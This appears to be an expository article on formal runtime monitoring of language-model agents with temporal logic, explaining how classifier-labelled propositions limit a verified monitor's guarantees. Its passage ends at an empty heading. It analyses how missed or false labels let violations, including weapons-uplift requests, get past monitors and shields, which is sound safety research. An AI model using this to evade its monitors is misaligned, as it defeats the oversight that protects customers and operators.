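# Classifier-decided propositions in formal policies for language-model agents

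## What are the basic statements in an agent policy, and who decides whether they hold?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Companies that deploy agents write usage policies for them, and many of the rules concern the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give examples from customer service and finance: the agent must not ship a product before the payment clears, and it must not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. An engineer can write such a rule as a formula of temporal logic, a branch of logic for statements about sequences of events, and a small program can check a running agent against the formula. Computer scientists call this runtime verification, as opposed to proving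 in advance that a system will never misbehave.

Every such formula is built from statements with no logical parts of their own, such as "this email goes outside the company" or "this message contains personal data". Logicians call them atomic propositions, and each one is true or false at a given moment. Temporal logic determines what follows from those truth values, but not the values themselves. For a language-model agent, a classifier or a second language model usually decides whether each proposition is true, and it makes mistakes.

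### One assistant, three rules

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant that can read a customer's accounts and send email, both within the bank and to anyone outside it. A session is one run of the assistant from start to end, and it consists of steps. Each step is either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request from the model to run a piece of software with given arguments. Three rules for this assistant serve as examples throughout.

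**Rule 1.** No email that leaves the bank contains personal data.
`G(send_external implies not personal_data)`

**Rule 2.** After a request for weapons uplift, the assistant gives no technical procedure for the rest of the session. (Uplift is help that brings someone closer to building a weapon than they could get alone.)
`G(uplift_request implies G not procedure)`

**Rule 3.** Personal data leaves the bank only if the customer has already consented.
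`G((send_external and personal_data) implies O consent)`

Rule 3 is a weaker alternative to Rule 1. Any session that satisfies Rule 1 also satisfies Rule 3, because no email in it meets the condition on the left side of Rule 3. From here on, we assume that these formulas correctly translate what the bank's lawyers meant.

The capital letters are temporal operators. Notation varies: Alamdari and colleagues draw boxes and diamonds, *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses letters, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* spells the words out. The letters here have these meanings:

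- `G p` (always): p holds at this step and at every later step.
- `F p` (eventually): p holds now or at some later step.
- `X p` (next): p holds at the step that comes next.
- `p U q` (until): q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.
- `O p` (once): p holds now or held at some earlier step.

Nearly every policy rule starts with G ("always") because without it the rule would apply only to the present moment. The Linux kernel documentation gives the example "RAIN imply eventually not RAIN", which covers only rain falling now. With "always" in front, it means that all rain eventually stops. The bank's three rules use only G and O, but other rules would need other operators. `G(complaint implies F ticket)` requires every complaint to lead to a ticket eventually. `G(fraud_report implies X freeze_card)` requires the assistant to freeze the card at the step right after a fraud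 report. `(not read_account) U identity_checked` forbids reading the account until identity has been checked, and requires that check to happen eventually.

### From a session to a verdict

Checking a session starts with recording the set of atomic propositions that hold at each step. The sequence of these sets is the trace. The labeller, which papers call a labelling function, is whatever decides which propositions go into each set. The monitor is the program that reads the trace and reports a verdict on the formula.

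The monitor reports "violated" when no continuation of the session could still satisfy the formula, "satisfied" when no continuation could break it, and "undecided" otherwise. While a session is open, the verdict on Rule 1 or Rule 2 can only be undecided or violated, since a later step may always break the rule. Rules built on F can't be reported as violated while the session is open, since a later step may still satisfy them. For example, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the rule `G(search implies F cite)`, under which the agent must follow every search with a citation. After a search without a citation, the rule isn't yet broken because the citation may still come, so *AgentLTL* checks rules of this type only once the run has finished.

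Here is a session of five steps, checked against Rule 3.

| Step | What happens | Propositions that hold | Stored bit | Verdict on Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads the customer's account | personal_data | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | It emails a shop to ask for a refund form | send_external | 0 | undecided |
| 3 | It asks the customer whether it may send the shop her account details | none | 0 | undecided |
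| 4 | She replies: "Yes, go ahead" | consent | 1 | satisfied |
| 5 | It emails the shop her name and account number | send_external, personal_data | 1 | satisfied |

The stored bit is the value of `O consent`. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), Havelund and Roşu showed how to compute such operators by looking only one step back. "Once p" is true now if p is true now or if "once p" was true at the previous step. At each step, the monitor sets the bit to 1 if it was already 1 or if consent holds, then checks the rest of the rule. Step 1 has personal data but no outgoing email, and step 2 has an outgoing email without personal data. Step 5 is the only step with both, and the bit is 1 by then.

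The monitor doesn't need to keep a copy of the conversation. Havelund and Roşu found that one bit per temporal operator is enough for formulas about the past, and that running time grows linearly with the length of the trace. A monitor for Rule 3 must also record any violation, because a violation is final. If steps 4 and 5 were swapped, the email would go out while the bit was still 0, and the customer's later consent would not undo the violation.

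In the table, Rule 3 is permanently satisfied at step 4, before the sensitive email exists. A single label of consent makes `O consent` true for the rest of the session, so no later email can break the rule, regardless of its content or recipient.

Rule 2 also needs one bit of memory, to record whether an uplift request has occurred. Alamdari and colleagues keep this memory in the formula itself, using a technique called progression. At each step, their monitor rewrites the formula into one that the rest of the session must satisfy. Rule 2 stays unchanged until an uplift request occurs, when it becomes `G not procedure`. If a procedure then appears, the formula becomes "false" and the verdict is "violated". A person can read the remaining formula, and the monitor can add a reminder based on it to the agent's prompt.

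Rule 1 needs no memory beyond the verdict. A per-call guardrail, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a check on the pending tool call alone, could enforce it. The same guardrail could not enforce Rule 3, because it would check only the email at step 5 and not the consent at step 4.

A shield is a monitor that, besides reporting violations, blocks or replaces an action that would break the formula. Elkoussy and Perez add the proposed tool call to the trace so far, check the result, and let the call run only if it definitely breaks none of the rules that a partial trace can decide. How strictly a shield enforces the rules is a design choice. In Elkoussy and Perez's mildest setting, a blocked call goes through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments, while a stricter setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Alamdari and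 colleagues prefer to replace the action, either by drawing a new output from the same model or by passing the step to a safer one.

### Propositions that code can read, and propositions that someone must interpret

This arrangement predates language models. Havelund and Roşu built theirs for Java programs at NASA, where the atomic propositions were conditions on program variables and the program emitted an event whenever one of them changed. Temporal rules later spread to driving and robot control, as *SpecGuard* (2026) recounts. There, a proposition such as "pedestrian ahead" came from cameras and perception software, which can misread a scene.

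An agent's session contains propositions of both sorts. `send_external` is close to a program variable. An email leaves the bank through a tool call with a name and a recipient field, so a few lines of code can compare the recipient's domain with a list of the bank's own. Elkoussy and Perez build their rule language on this kind of data. They record each step's tool name, arguments, result and position in the run. A typical proposition is "the agent called search with the query foo", which code decides without a model. Such code can still be wrong (an internal mailing list may have outside members), but it makes the same mistake every time, and an engineer who finds the fault can fix it once.

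`personal_data` is harder to check. A pattern match will find most account numbers because they have a fixed format, but it will miss "the teacher on Mill Lane who missed two mortgage payments", which identifies a person to anyone in the village. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) similarly distinguishes syntactic monitoring, which filters a model's output for forbidden words or patterns, from semantic monitoring, which enforces the safety constraints of a domain.

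`uplift_request` has almost no textual pattern to match, because a toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same question. *SpecGuard*, which studies jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) that unfold over several turns, describes how broad rules about dialogue penalise harmless conversations on sensitive topics, while narrow ones miss attacks that proceed through innocent-looking turns. `procedure` has the same problem, since a general account of how a poison works gradually turns into instructions as it gets more detailed. `consent` is also hard to judge, because people's replies range from "yes" to "fine, whatever gets this sorted".

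The bank needs a model to decide whether each proposition holds, either a classifier trained on examples or a language model prompted with a written description of the proposition. People might be the best labellers for a handful of sessions, but they cannot label thousands of sessions a day when customers expect answers within seconds. Nor can an engineer list in code every way of asking for help with a weapon. TemporalGuard, a system described in the survey *SoK* (2026), works along these lines. It treats a conversation as a trace, turns messages into atomic propositions, and checks rules about the past against them. Alamdari and colleagues also recommend using language models to label events and logic to reason about their order.

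The drawback is that the labels can be wrong in a way that `send_external` cannot. *CaMeLoT* (2026) argues that classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs "remain probabilistic", and *Soteria* (2026) makes the same point about guardrails that ask a second language model whether an action complies. Both papers argue for a rival design, which is a reason to emphasize this weakness, but I know of no serious disagreement on this point.

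A label can also depend on earlier messages. At step 4 the customer wrote "Yes, go ahead", which counts as consent only because of the question at step 3. Alamdari and colleagues therefore define the labelling function over the whole sequence of inputs and outputs so far, and treat a function of only the last exchange as the simplest case.

That blurs the division of labour somewhat, because the labeller also needs a memory. The monitor's memory is one exact bit, but the labeller's is a model's reading of a long conversation. The bank also has to decide what each proposition means from step to step. Rule 3 uses O, so it assumes that `consent` holds at the step where the customer gives it. If she later writes "actually, don't send that", the monitor's bit stays at 1.

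### Counting the labeller's mistakes

Every session has two traces. The true trace lists the propositions that held at each step, and the labelled trace lists those that the labeller reported. The monitor reads only the labelled trace, and Alamdari and colleagues assume that the labeller never errs when they prove their monitor sound.

Three numbers describe how inaccurate one label can be. In an invented example, the assistant sends 1,000 emails outside the bank, and careful readers later determine which ones contained personal data.

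| | Labeller marks personal_data true | Labeller marks it false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email contains personal data | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Email contains none | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, b, is the share of true cases that the labeller marks false, here 5 of 50, or 10%. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of false cases that it marks true, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The prevalence, p, is the share of cases in the traffic where the proposition is true, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

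Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for these numbers. The labeller in the table is right 97.6% of the time, but one that always answered "no personal data" would be right 95% of the time while missing every case of personal data.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on prevalence. In the table, 45 of the 64 alarms are correct, about 70%. Suppose the same labeller, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, read 10,000 emails of which only 50 contained personal data. It would still catch 45 of them, but it would also raise 199 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. A shield for Rule 1 would then hold back 199 harmless emails along with 45 that break the rule, and let the other 5 violations through.

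## What does a verified monitor guarantee when a classifier supplies its labels?

A monitor that has been proved correct would still let through the five emails that the labeller missed in the last example. Alamdari and colleagues state this limit in their theorem. Their monitor is sound "given a perfect labeling function", meaning one that assigns every relevant proposition and no incorrect ones, and therefore has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of zero. Under that condition, for any formula in their logic, a report of "violated" means that no continuation of the session can satisfy the formula, and a report of "satisfied" means that no continuation can violate it.

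The theorem is silent about "undecided", which is the verdict on Rules 1 and 2 throughout a well-behaved session.

### Why the proof goes through

At each step, the monitor rewrites the formula by progression, using these rules:

- An atomic proposition becomes "true" if the labeller reported it at this step, and "false" otherwise.
- For `not`, `and` and `or`, the monitor rewrites each part separately.
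- `X p` becomes `p`.
- `G p` becomes "p, rewritten, and `G p`".
- `F p` becomes "p, rewritten, or `F p`".
- `p U q` becomes "q, rewritten, or else p, rewritten, and `p U q`".

Ordinary simplification then reduces "true and A" to A and "false and A" to "false". Here is the complaint rule from earlier, `G(complaint implies F ticket)`, over four steps.

| Step | Propositions reported | What the rest of the session must satisfy |
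|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `G(complaint implies F ticket)` |
| 2 | complaint | `F ticket and G(complaint implies F ticket)` |
| 3 | none | `F ticket and G(complaint implies F ticket)` |
| 4 | ticket | `G(complaint implies F ticket)` |

The complaint at step 2 adds an obligation, `F ticket`, which stays in the formula until someone opens a ticket.

The proof works because each rewriting rule is an equivalence. For example, "always p" is true from this step on exactly when p is true now and "always p" is true from the next step on. The rules for the other operators work the same way, so a whole trace satisfies the original formula exactly when the part after step 1 satisfies the rewritten one. Alamdari and colleagues take this one-step result from Bacchus and Kabanza's work on planning. Applying it once per step extends the equivalence to any point in the session. If the formula has been rewritten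 to "false" by then, no future can satisfy the original, and if it has been rewritten to "true", no future can violate the original.

Their logic only looks forward, so the theorem doesn't cover Rule 3 as it stands, with its O ("once"). An engineer can restate the rule, writing `leak` for "send_external and personal_data":

`(G not leak) or ((not leak) U consent)`

In words, the assistant either never sends such an email or sends none before the customer consents. This is equivalent to Rule 3, and the theorem applies to it.

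Progression can also report "undecided" for a formula that no session can satisfy. Suppose one department forbids all external email, `G not send_external`, and another requires a confirmation to go out eventually, `F send_external`. No session can satisfy both rules, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But at every step without an external email, the monitor rewrites the pair of rules into the same pair and reports "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge such cases and cite an argument by Bauer and Falcone that they seldom occur in real specifications. They don't arise for the bank's three rules, because a violation in the labels turns the formula into "false" at the step where it occurs, so "undecided" means that the labels so far contain no violation.

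### Correct about the labels, correct about the session

This argument holds regardless of where the labels came from. If the bank labelled its emails by tossing a coin, the monitor would still report correctly on the resulting trace. Alamdari and colleagues define "satisfied" and "violated" in terms of the labelling function's output, so the verdict is correct about the labelled trace however accurate the labeller is. They leave their own monitor out of one set of experiments because, "assuming the labels are correct, it makes no mistakes".

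But the bank cares whether the verdict is correct about what the customer and the assistant did. The theorem guarantees this only if the labeller is perfect. Suppose the assistant emails an outside firm about "the teacher on Mill Lane who missed two mortgage payments", and the classifier finds no personal data in the email. The monitor then reports no violation of Rule 1. The proof is still valid because the verdict is correct about the labelled trace, but the verdict is false about the session.

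### What has to hold between the proof and the bank

Wrong labels are only one reason a proof about a monitor may not apply to the real system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says much of the difficulty of formal methods lies in the gaps between them. For the proof about the bank's monitor to apply in practice, four premises have to hold.

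| Premise | How it could fail at the bank | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula means what the policy means | The lawyers wanted consent to lapse when a customer withdraws it, but under Rule 3 it never lapses | Review by the people who wrote the policy |
| The trace records every relevant event | The assistant runs a script that sends an email, and the log shows only "run script" | Control over every route out of the bank |
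| The labels are right | The classifier overlooks the teacher on Mill Lane | Comparison with careful human readers |
| The running code matches the proved algorithm | A programmer changes how the monitor resets | A separate proof about the code, or tests |

The soundness theorem proves none of these premises. It covers only how an algorithm on paper gets from a labelled trace to a verdict. A separate proof could establish the premise about the code, since engineers have verified whole pieces of software before, including the seL4 operating-system kernel.

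That premise is easy to break by accident. Alamdari and colleagues describe a variant of their monitor that returns to the original formula after each definite verdict, partly because a noisy label would otherwise mark a session as violated permanently. They state the theorem for the version without resets. In the bank's five-step session, the customer consents at step 4, so the variant would report Rule 3 satisfied and reset. When the assistant emails her account number at step 5, the variant would report a violation because she has not consented since the reset.

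Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the machine they are using. This is harder for outsiders, such as people using a chatbot over the internet, because they can't inspect the machine at all. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers that cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular system, although she accepts that the hardware would also have to be trustworthy.

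The monitor also can't check the premise about labels. *SoK* points out that past-time temporal logic has no arithmetic, so it can't express a limit on the rate of false positives over a recent window. A richer language could express the limit, but someone would still have to find out which alarms were false.

### A shield also needs something to permit

When a shield blocks an action, the assistant has to do something else, and a correct verdict doesn't ensure that any permitted action exists. Suppose the bank has these two rules:

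`G(fraud_report implies X freeze_card)`
`G(freeze_card implies O identity_checked)`

A customer reports fraud in her first message, before the assistant has checked her identity. Checking her identity and freezing the card are separate tool calls, so the assistant can't do both in one step. Freezing the card breaks the identity rule, and any other action breaks the fraud rule. The monitor would correctly report a violation either way, but the shield has no action it can allow.

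To rule this out, an engineer must show that in every situation the session can reach, and for every message a customer might send, at least one action avoids violating the formula and leads to a situation where this is also true. The interventions of Alamdari and colleagues don't come with such a proof. Their definition requires only that the replacement be no more likely to lead to a violation than the original action. Their resampling method draws new outputs until one passes a threshold, which may never happen. In their experiments, they draw five outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations, but all five may lead to violations.

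The bank's Rules 1 to 3 are easier in this respect because they only forbid things, so the assistant can always comply by refusing. Ammann describes a general design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more conservative one. The system repeatedly checks a short way ahead that the conservative controller could still restore safety, and hands over control while it still can. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe. At the bank, the conservative controller could be a fixed message that passes the customer to an employee. Since the text never changes, staff can settle its labels in advance instead of relying on the classifier to recognise a refusal as harmless.

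### How much doubt the proof removes

Suppose that the formula means what the policy means and that the trace is complete. Call a verdict wrong if it differs from the one the formula deserves on the true trace. In every session with a wrong verdict, either at least one relevant label was wrong, or all of them were right and the monitor reasoned badly. The chance of a wrong verdict therefore has a simple upper bound:

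`P(wrong verdict) ≤ P(some relevant label is wrong) + P(faulty reasoning on correct labels)`

It is only an upper bound, because a wrong label can leave the verdict unchanged, for instance when another email has already broken Rule 1. For the bank's three rules, a proof of soundness and a faithful implementation reduce the reasoning term to zero but do not change the label term.

The label term can be large. The bank's hypothetical labeller was wrong on 24 of 1,000 outgoing emails, or 2.4%. If a session has ten outgoing emails and code identifies them correctly, only their ten `personal_data` labels matter for Rule 1. The chance that at least one of these labels is wrong is at most ten times 2.4%, or 24%, whether or not the mistakes are independent.

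A slightly tighter figure follows from a footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. If a model of the world is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. The same calculation works for labels if each one still has a 2.4% chance of being wrong when all the labels before it are right. The chance that all ten are right is then 0.976^10, or about 78.4%, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about 21.6%.

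Suppose the bank's old monitor had a bug that spoiled one session in 1,000. Replacing it with a verified one lowers the ceiling from 21.7% to 21.6%. The gain would be much larger if the bank had previously used a language model to track the order of events. Alamdari and colleagues found that such models get worse at this task as the events get further apart.

### Whether this counts as assurance

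Researchers disagree about how useful a guarantee is when it depends on the classifier's labels being correct. Most of the published argument is about a more ambitious proposal, the "guaranteed safe AI" of Dalrymple and colleagues. It combines a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

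Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0 to Level 7 by how much safety each would give if implemented successfully. The bank's monitor, a temporal formula that relies on a classifier for its labels, fits Level 4, where specifications have logic at the top and neural components that connect human concepts to states of the world. Level 2 includes a plain-English policy that a black-box AI system interprets. Because the ranking assumes successful implementation, the bank can't use it to judge whether its classifier is good enough.

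The main defence of conditional guarantees is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Ammann, a co-author of the paper, concedes that the guarantees concern a model and not the world, but adds that people can inspect and improve an explicit model. A commenter on her post argues that if each module and the connections between modules have guarantees, any remaining error must come from a mismatch between the world and the model or the specification.

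Staff at the bank can hire readers to check a thousand labels of `personal_data` without teaching them any temporal logic. Alamdari and colleagues' monitor also records the steps, labels and rewritten formulas that led to each verdict, so a reviewer can trace a false alarm to the label that caused it. The record is less useful for misses, because the monitor adds an entry only when the formula changes, and an overlooked email under Rule 1 doesn't change it.

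Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this kind of relocation achieves much. He says of guaranteed safe AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in the program would not cause it to fail, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By one analysis he cites, software accounted for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so even perfect verification would have left the other 80%.

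Dickson would find the proposal much more reasonable if its advocates promised rough estimates of failure rates instead of guarantees. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can also establish an upper limit on a probability. That is sound in general, but the bank's limit still relies on an estimate. The two-term bound is a proved inequality, but the number used in it for `personal_data` comes from a sample of emails that people have read. Ammann also doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, since natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. The bank's rules need only a handful of propositions, not a full definition of safety, but several of those propositions are judgements about natural language.

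The defence comes from a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which also argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in an AI system, because later inputs may differ from the test inputs and attackers may find failures that testers missed. Both objections apply to the classifier, and testing is the bank's main evidence about it. The proof does confine the doubt to the classifier, which staff can test. A good sample may settle most of that doubt for ordinary customers, but it may not for a customer who is trying to get a weapons recipe past the classifier.

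Alamdari and colleagues warn that companies that trust monitoring too much might deploy unsafe systems. This prediction is plausible because companies can easily advertise a monitor as "formally verified" and tend to leave out the condition "given a perfect labeling function". In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if anyone believed they already had a guarantee.

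Some of the literature describes the guarantee more modestly. *SoK* presents runtime verification as a complement to verifying a whole system in advance, which is impractical when the system contains a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, treats the safety of such agents as probabilistic. Ferrando suggests that regulators could ask for formal monitors together with statistical measures of confidence. If the bank followed that suggestion, it would have to publish its labeller's miss rate next to the theorem.

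## How does a wrong label change the verdict on a whole session?

A miss rate describes a single label, but a session can contain hundreds of labels, and a regulator would want to know how often the verdict on a whole session is wrong. That depends on the rule, because some errors affect only one email, while others change what the assistant may do until the session ends.

The calculations for the three rules assume that the labeller's errors are independent, meaning that an error on one message doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Real classifiers often break this assumption, because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same kind of text. All the rates are invented, and the code that labels `send_external` makes no errors.

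### Rule 1: each error affects one email

Suppose the assistant tries to send 1,000 emails outside the bank, and 1% of them contain personal data. The classifier misses 5% of those and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. A shield blocks every email that the classifier labels as containing personal data.

| | Calculation | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with personal data | 1,000 × 1% | 10 |
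| Leaks | 10 × 5% | 0.5 |
| Correct blocks | 10 × 95% | 9.5 |
| False blocks | 990 × 2% | 19.8 |

With a prevalence of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, each email has a 0.05% chance of being a leak. If the emails and the classifier's errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 emails is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or about 39%. This is below 50%, even though the average is half a leak per 1,000 emails, because some batches contain two or more. To bring the chance down to 1% at the same prevalence, the bank would need to cut its miss rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

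The shield blocks about 29 emails, and only a third of those blocks are correct. A false block is a nuisance, but it affects only that email, because a blocked email is never sent and so never enters the trace. The shield evaluates the next email using that email's own labels.

A monitor that only reports violations does worse, because a single false alarm permanently sets its verdict to "violated". In a session with ten harmless outgoing emails, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, again assuming independent errors.

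### Rule 2: a false alarm lasts for the rest of the session

Under Rule 2, one message labelled as an uplift request bars the assistant from giving technical procedures for the rest of the session. If the labeller wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless messages is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Most conversations of this length would therefore end under a restriction that the customer did nothing to cause. For example, the assistant might refuse to explain how to reset a card reader because the labeller misread a question about garden fertiliser sixty messages earlier.

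Half of these sessions are under the restriction by message 69. To keep wrongful restrictions to 5% of 100-message sessions, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,000. A labeller that labels 99% of harmless messages correctly isn't nearly accurate enough for a rule with this kind of memory.

The same memory makes misses less serious, because the labeller needs to catch only one real uplift request to set the bit. Suppose it misses 20% of these requests, and a user makes three separate ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all three is 0.2^3, or 0.8%.

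That figure is slightly optimistic for two reasons. First, it applies only to procedures that come after the third request. If the assistant answers the first request immediately, the labeller has had only one chance to detect a request, and it fails 20% of the time. Second, the shield also has to recognise the procedure. If the labeller misses 20% of procedures too, a procedure given in a single message after all three requests gets through with probability 1 − 0.992 × 0.8, or about 21%, assuming the two kinds of error are also independent of each other. Almost all of that risk comes from the procedure label, which the labeller has only one chance to get right.

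### Rule 3: a false permission also lasts

Rule 3 stores a permission, so the consequences of labelling errors are reversed. Suppose the labeller assigns `consent` to 1% of the messages that don't give it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-turn session in which the customer never consents is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. After the first such error, the rule allows the assistant to send her data to anyone.

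A leak also requires an email, so suppose that at the end of such a session the assistant tries to send the customer's account number to a shop. Under Rule 1, the email is sent only if the classifier misses the personal data, which happens 5% of the time. Under Rule 3, it is also sent if the consent bit is wrongly set. The chance that neither error occurs is 0.99^20 × 0.95, about 78%, so the email leaks about 22% of the time. The bank presumably chose Rule 3 to allow emails that customers had agreed to, but in sessions like this, the same classifier lets through more than four times as many forbidden emails under Rule 3 as under Rule 1.

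Missing a real consent does much less harm, because it annoys the customer but doesn't expose an account number. The assistant asks again and the customer says yes again. With a 10% miss rate and independent errors, only 1% of consenting customers would have to say yes a third time. The bank should therefore set a strict threshold for consent. If a stricter setting cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% but raised misses from 10% to 30%, the share of 20-turn sessions wrongly opened would fall from 18% to 2%, while the share of consenting customers who had to repeat themselves more than once would rise from 1% to about 9%.

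### Which errors can hide a violation

Misses are the dangerous errors for `personal_data` and `uplift_request`, while false alarms are the dangerous errors for `consent`. An engineer can work this out by counting negations in the formula. A proposition has positive polarity if it is under an even number of negations, including zero, and negative polarity if the number is odd. Being on the left side of an implication counts as one negation, because "A implies B" means "not A, or B". The temporal operators G, F, X, U and O don't affect the count.

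The useful result is this. Suppose that each proposition in a formula has only one polarity. Suppose also that the labeller errs in one direction only:

- It reports a negative proposition whenever that proposition holds, and perhaps at other times too.
- It reports a positive proposition only when that proposition holds, and perhaps not every time.

Then every "satisfied" verdict that is correct about the labelled trace is also correct about the true trace.

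The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula and builds up to the whole. It proves two claims about each part at each step of the session. If a part is under an even number of negations and holds on the labelled trace, it also holds on the true trace. If a part is under an odd number of negations and holds on the true trace, it also holds on the labelled trace.

For a single proposition, these claims restate the assumption about the labeller. If `not q` stands under an even number of negations, `q` stands under an odd number. Suppose `not q` holds on the labelled trace, so `q` fails there. By the second claim, `q` would hold on the labelled trace if it held on the true one, so `q` must also fail on the true trace. Therefore `not q` holds on the true trace, as the first claim requires. The same argument in the other direction covers `not q` under an odd number of negations.

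That leaves `and`, `or` and the temporal operators. Alamdari and colleagues define all of them except O. Each operator, including O, only requires its parts to hold at certain steps, so making the parts true at more steps can't make the combination false. The whole formula is not under any negation, so if it holds on the labelled trace, it also holds on the true one.

The argument above for whole traces extends to a "satisfied" verdict on an open session. If the same continuation, correctly labelled, is added to both traces, the labelled trace still satisfies the formula because the verdict was "satisfied", so the true trace does too. This holds for every continuation, so the verdict is sound.

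Rules 1 and 2 never receive the verdict "satisfied" while a session is open, but the same argument applies to "undecided". If some continuation of the labelled trace satisfies the formula, the same continuation of the true trace does too, so the session has not yet violated the rule. If all errors were in the safe direction, the bank's monitor would report every real violation of its three rules no later than the step at which it happened, but it would also report some violations that never happened. If all errors were in the opposite direction, every "violated" verdict would be correct, but the monitor might miss some violations.

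Here is what the result recommends for the bank.

| Rule | Report too often | Report too rarely | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send_external, personal_data | none | Customers whose harmless emails the shield blocks |
| 2 | uplift_request, procedure | none | Customers who lose access to harmless instructions |
| 3 | send_external, personal_data | consent | Customers who have to repeat their consent |

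If the labeller never reported consent, Rule 3 would have the same effect as Rule 1, because no email containing personal data could leave the bank. A labeller that marked every email as personal data would stop all external email. Both extremes are safe, so the bank can't set its thresholds from the polarity result alone. The bank can use that result only to distinguish errors that must be rare for safety from errors that only make the assistant less useful.

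The result also means that the soundness theorem needs a weaker premise. The bank's labeller can make errors, as long as none of them are dangerous. That is still hard to satisfy, since no classifier of `personal_data` has a miss rate of zero unless it flags everything.

### A rule with no safe direction

Some rules use the same proposition with both polarities. Suppose the bank wants its assistant to hand distressed customers to an employee, but has too few employees to take anyone else:

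`G((distress implies handover) and (handover implies distress))`

`distress` occurs negatively in the first half of the formula and positively in the second. If the labeller misses a distressed customer, the monitor overlooks the assistant's failure to hand her over. If the labeller marks a customer who is only in a hurry as distressed, the monitor overlooks an unnecessary handover. Both errors can hide a violation, so biasing the labeller towards either answer is unsafe.

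An engineer could get around this by using two labels, but the rule would then be impossible to satisfy in doubtful cases. A lenient label, `maybe_distress`, would replace the negative occurrence and lean towards yes, while a strict label, `surely_distress`, would replace the positive one and lean towards no. Each label then has a single polarity, so the result applies again. But when a customer triggers only the lenient label, the first half of the rule requires a handover and the second half forbids it. A shield would have no action it could allow, and the monitor would report a violation whatever the assistant did, though its verdicts would be sound. The bank would do better to decide which mistake it minds more and keep only the half of the rule that guards against it.

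### A bound that needs no independence

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. Mathematicians call this the union bound. If a session contains n labels that matter to the verdict, and each is wrong with a chance of at most e, then:

`P(at least one wrong label) ≤ n × e`

This holds however the errors depend on one another. The 24% bound for ten outgoing emails was one example. The same calculation can be used to find the error rate needed to meet a target. If a session has 1,000 labels and the bank wants at most a 1% chance that any of them is wrong, the error rate per label must be at most 1 in 100,000 to guarantee this with the bound. The bank's example labeller, which is wrong on 2.4% of outgoing emails, would need an error rate 2,400 times lower, and confirming such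 a low rate by testing would take a very large sample.

Assuming that errors are independent hardly loosens the requirement. The error rate e must then satisfy (1 − e)^1000 ≥ 0.99, which allows 1.005 errors in 100,000. When the target is strict, errors are so rare that two seldom fall in the same session, so the sum of the error probabilities counts very little twice.

The bank can get a tighter bound by using the polarity result to add up only the errors that could hide a violation. In the 20-turn session without consent, these are 20 possible false reports of consent at 1% each and one possible miss of personal data at 5%. They add up to 25%, compared with 22% if the errors are assumed to be independent. For Rule 1, the chance of a leak is 0.05% per email, so the bound for 1,000 emails is 50%, compared with 39% under independence. Neither sum includes false alarms about personal data.

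When errors are common, the bound is not very informative. For the 100 harmless messages under Rule 2, it is 100 × 1% = 100%, which rules nothing out. The real share of wrongly restricted sessions could be anywhere from 1%, if all the false alarms fell in the same few sessions, to 100%, if each session had exactly one. If the errors are independent, the share is 63%.

The 0.8% chance that the classifier misses all three uplift requests under Rule 2 depends more than any other figure here on the assumption that errors are independent. Without that assumption, the bank knows only that the chance is at most 20%, because missing all three can't be likelier than missing any particular one. The true figure could be close to 20% if the three requests are rewordings of one idea that the classifier fails to recognise. Multiplying small error rates can therefore understate the chance that all the errors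 occur, whereas their sum is still an upper bound on the chance of at least one error.

### What the theory of noisy monitoring adds

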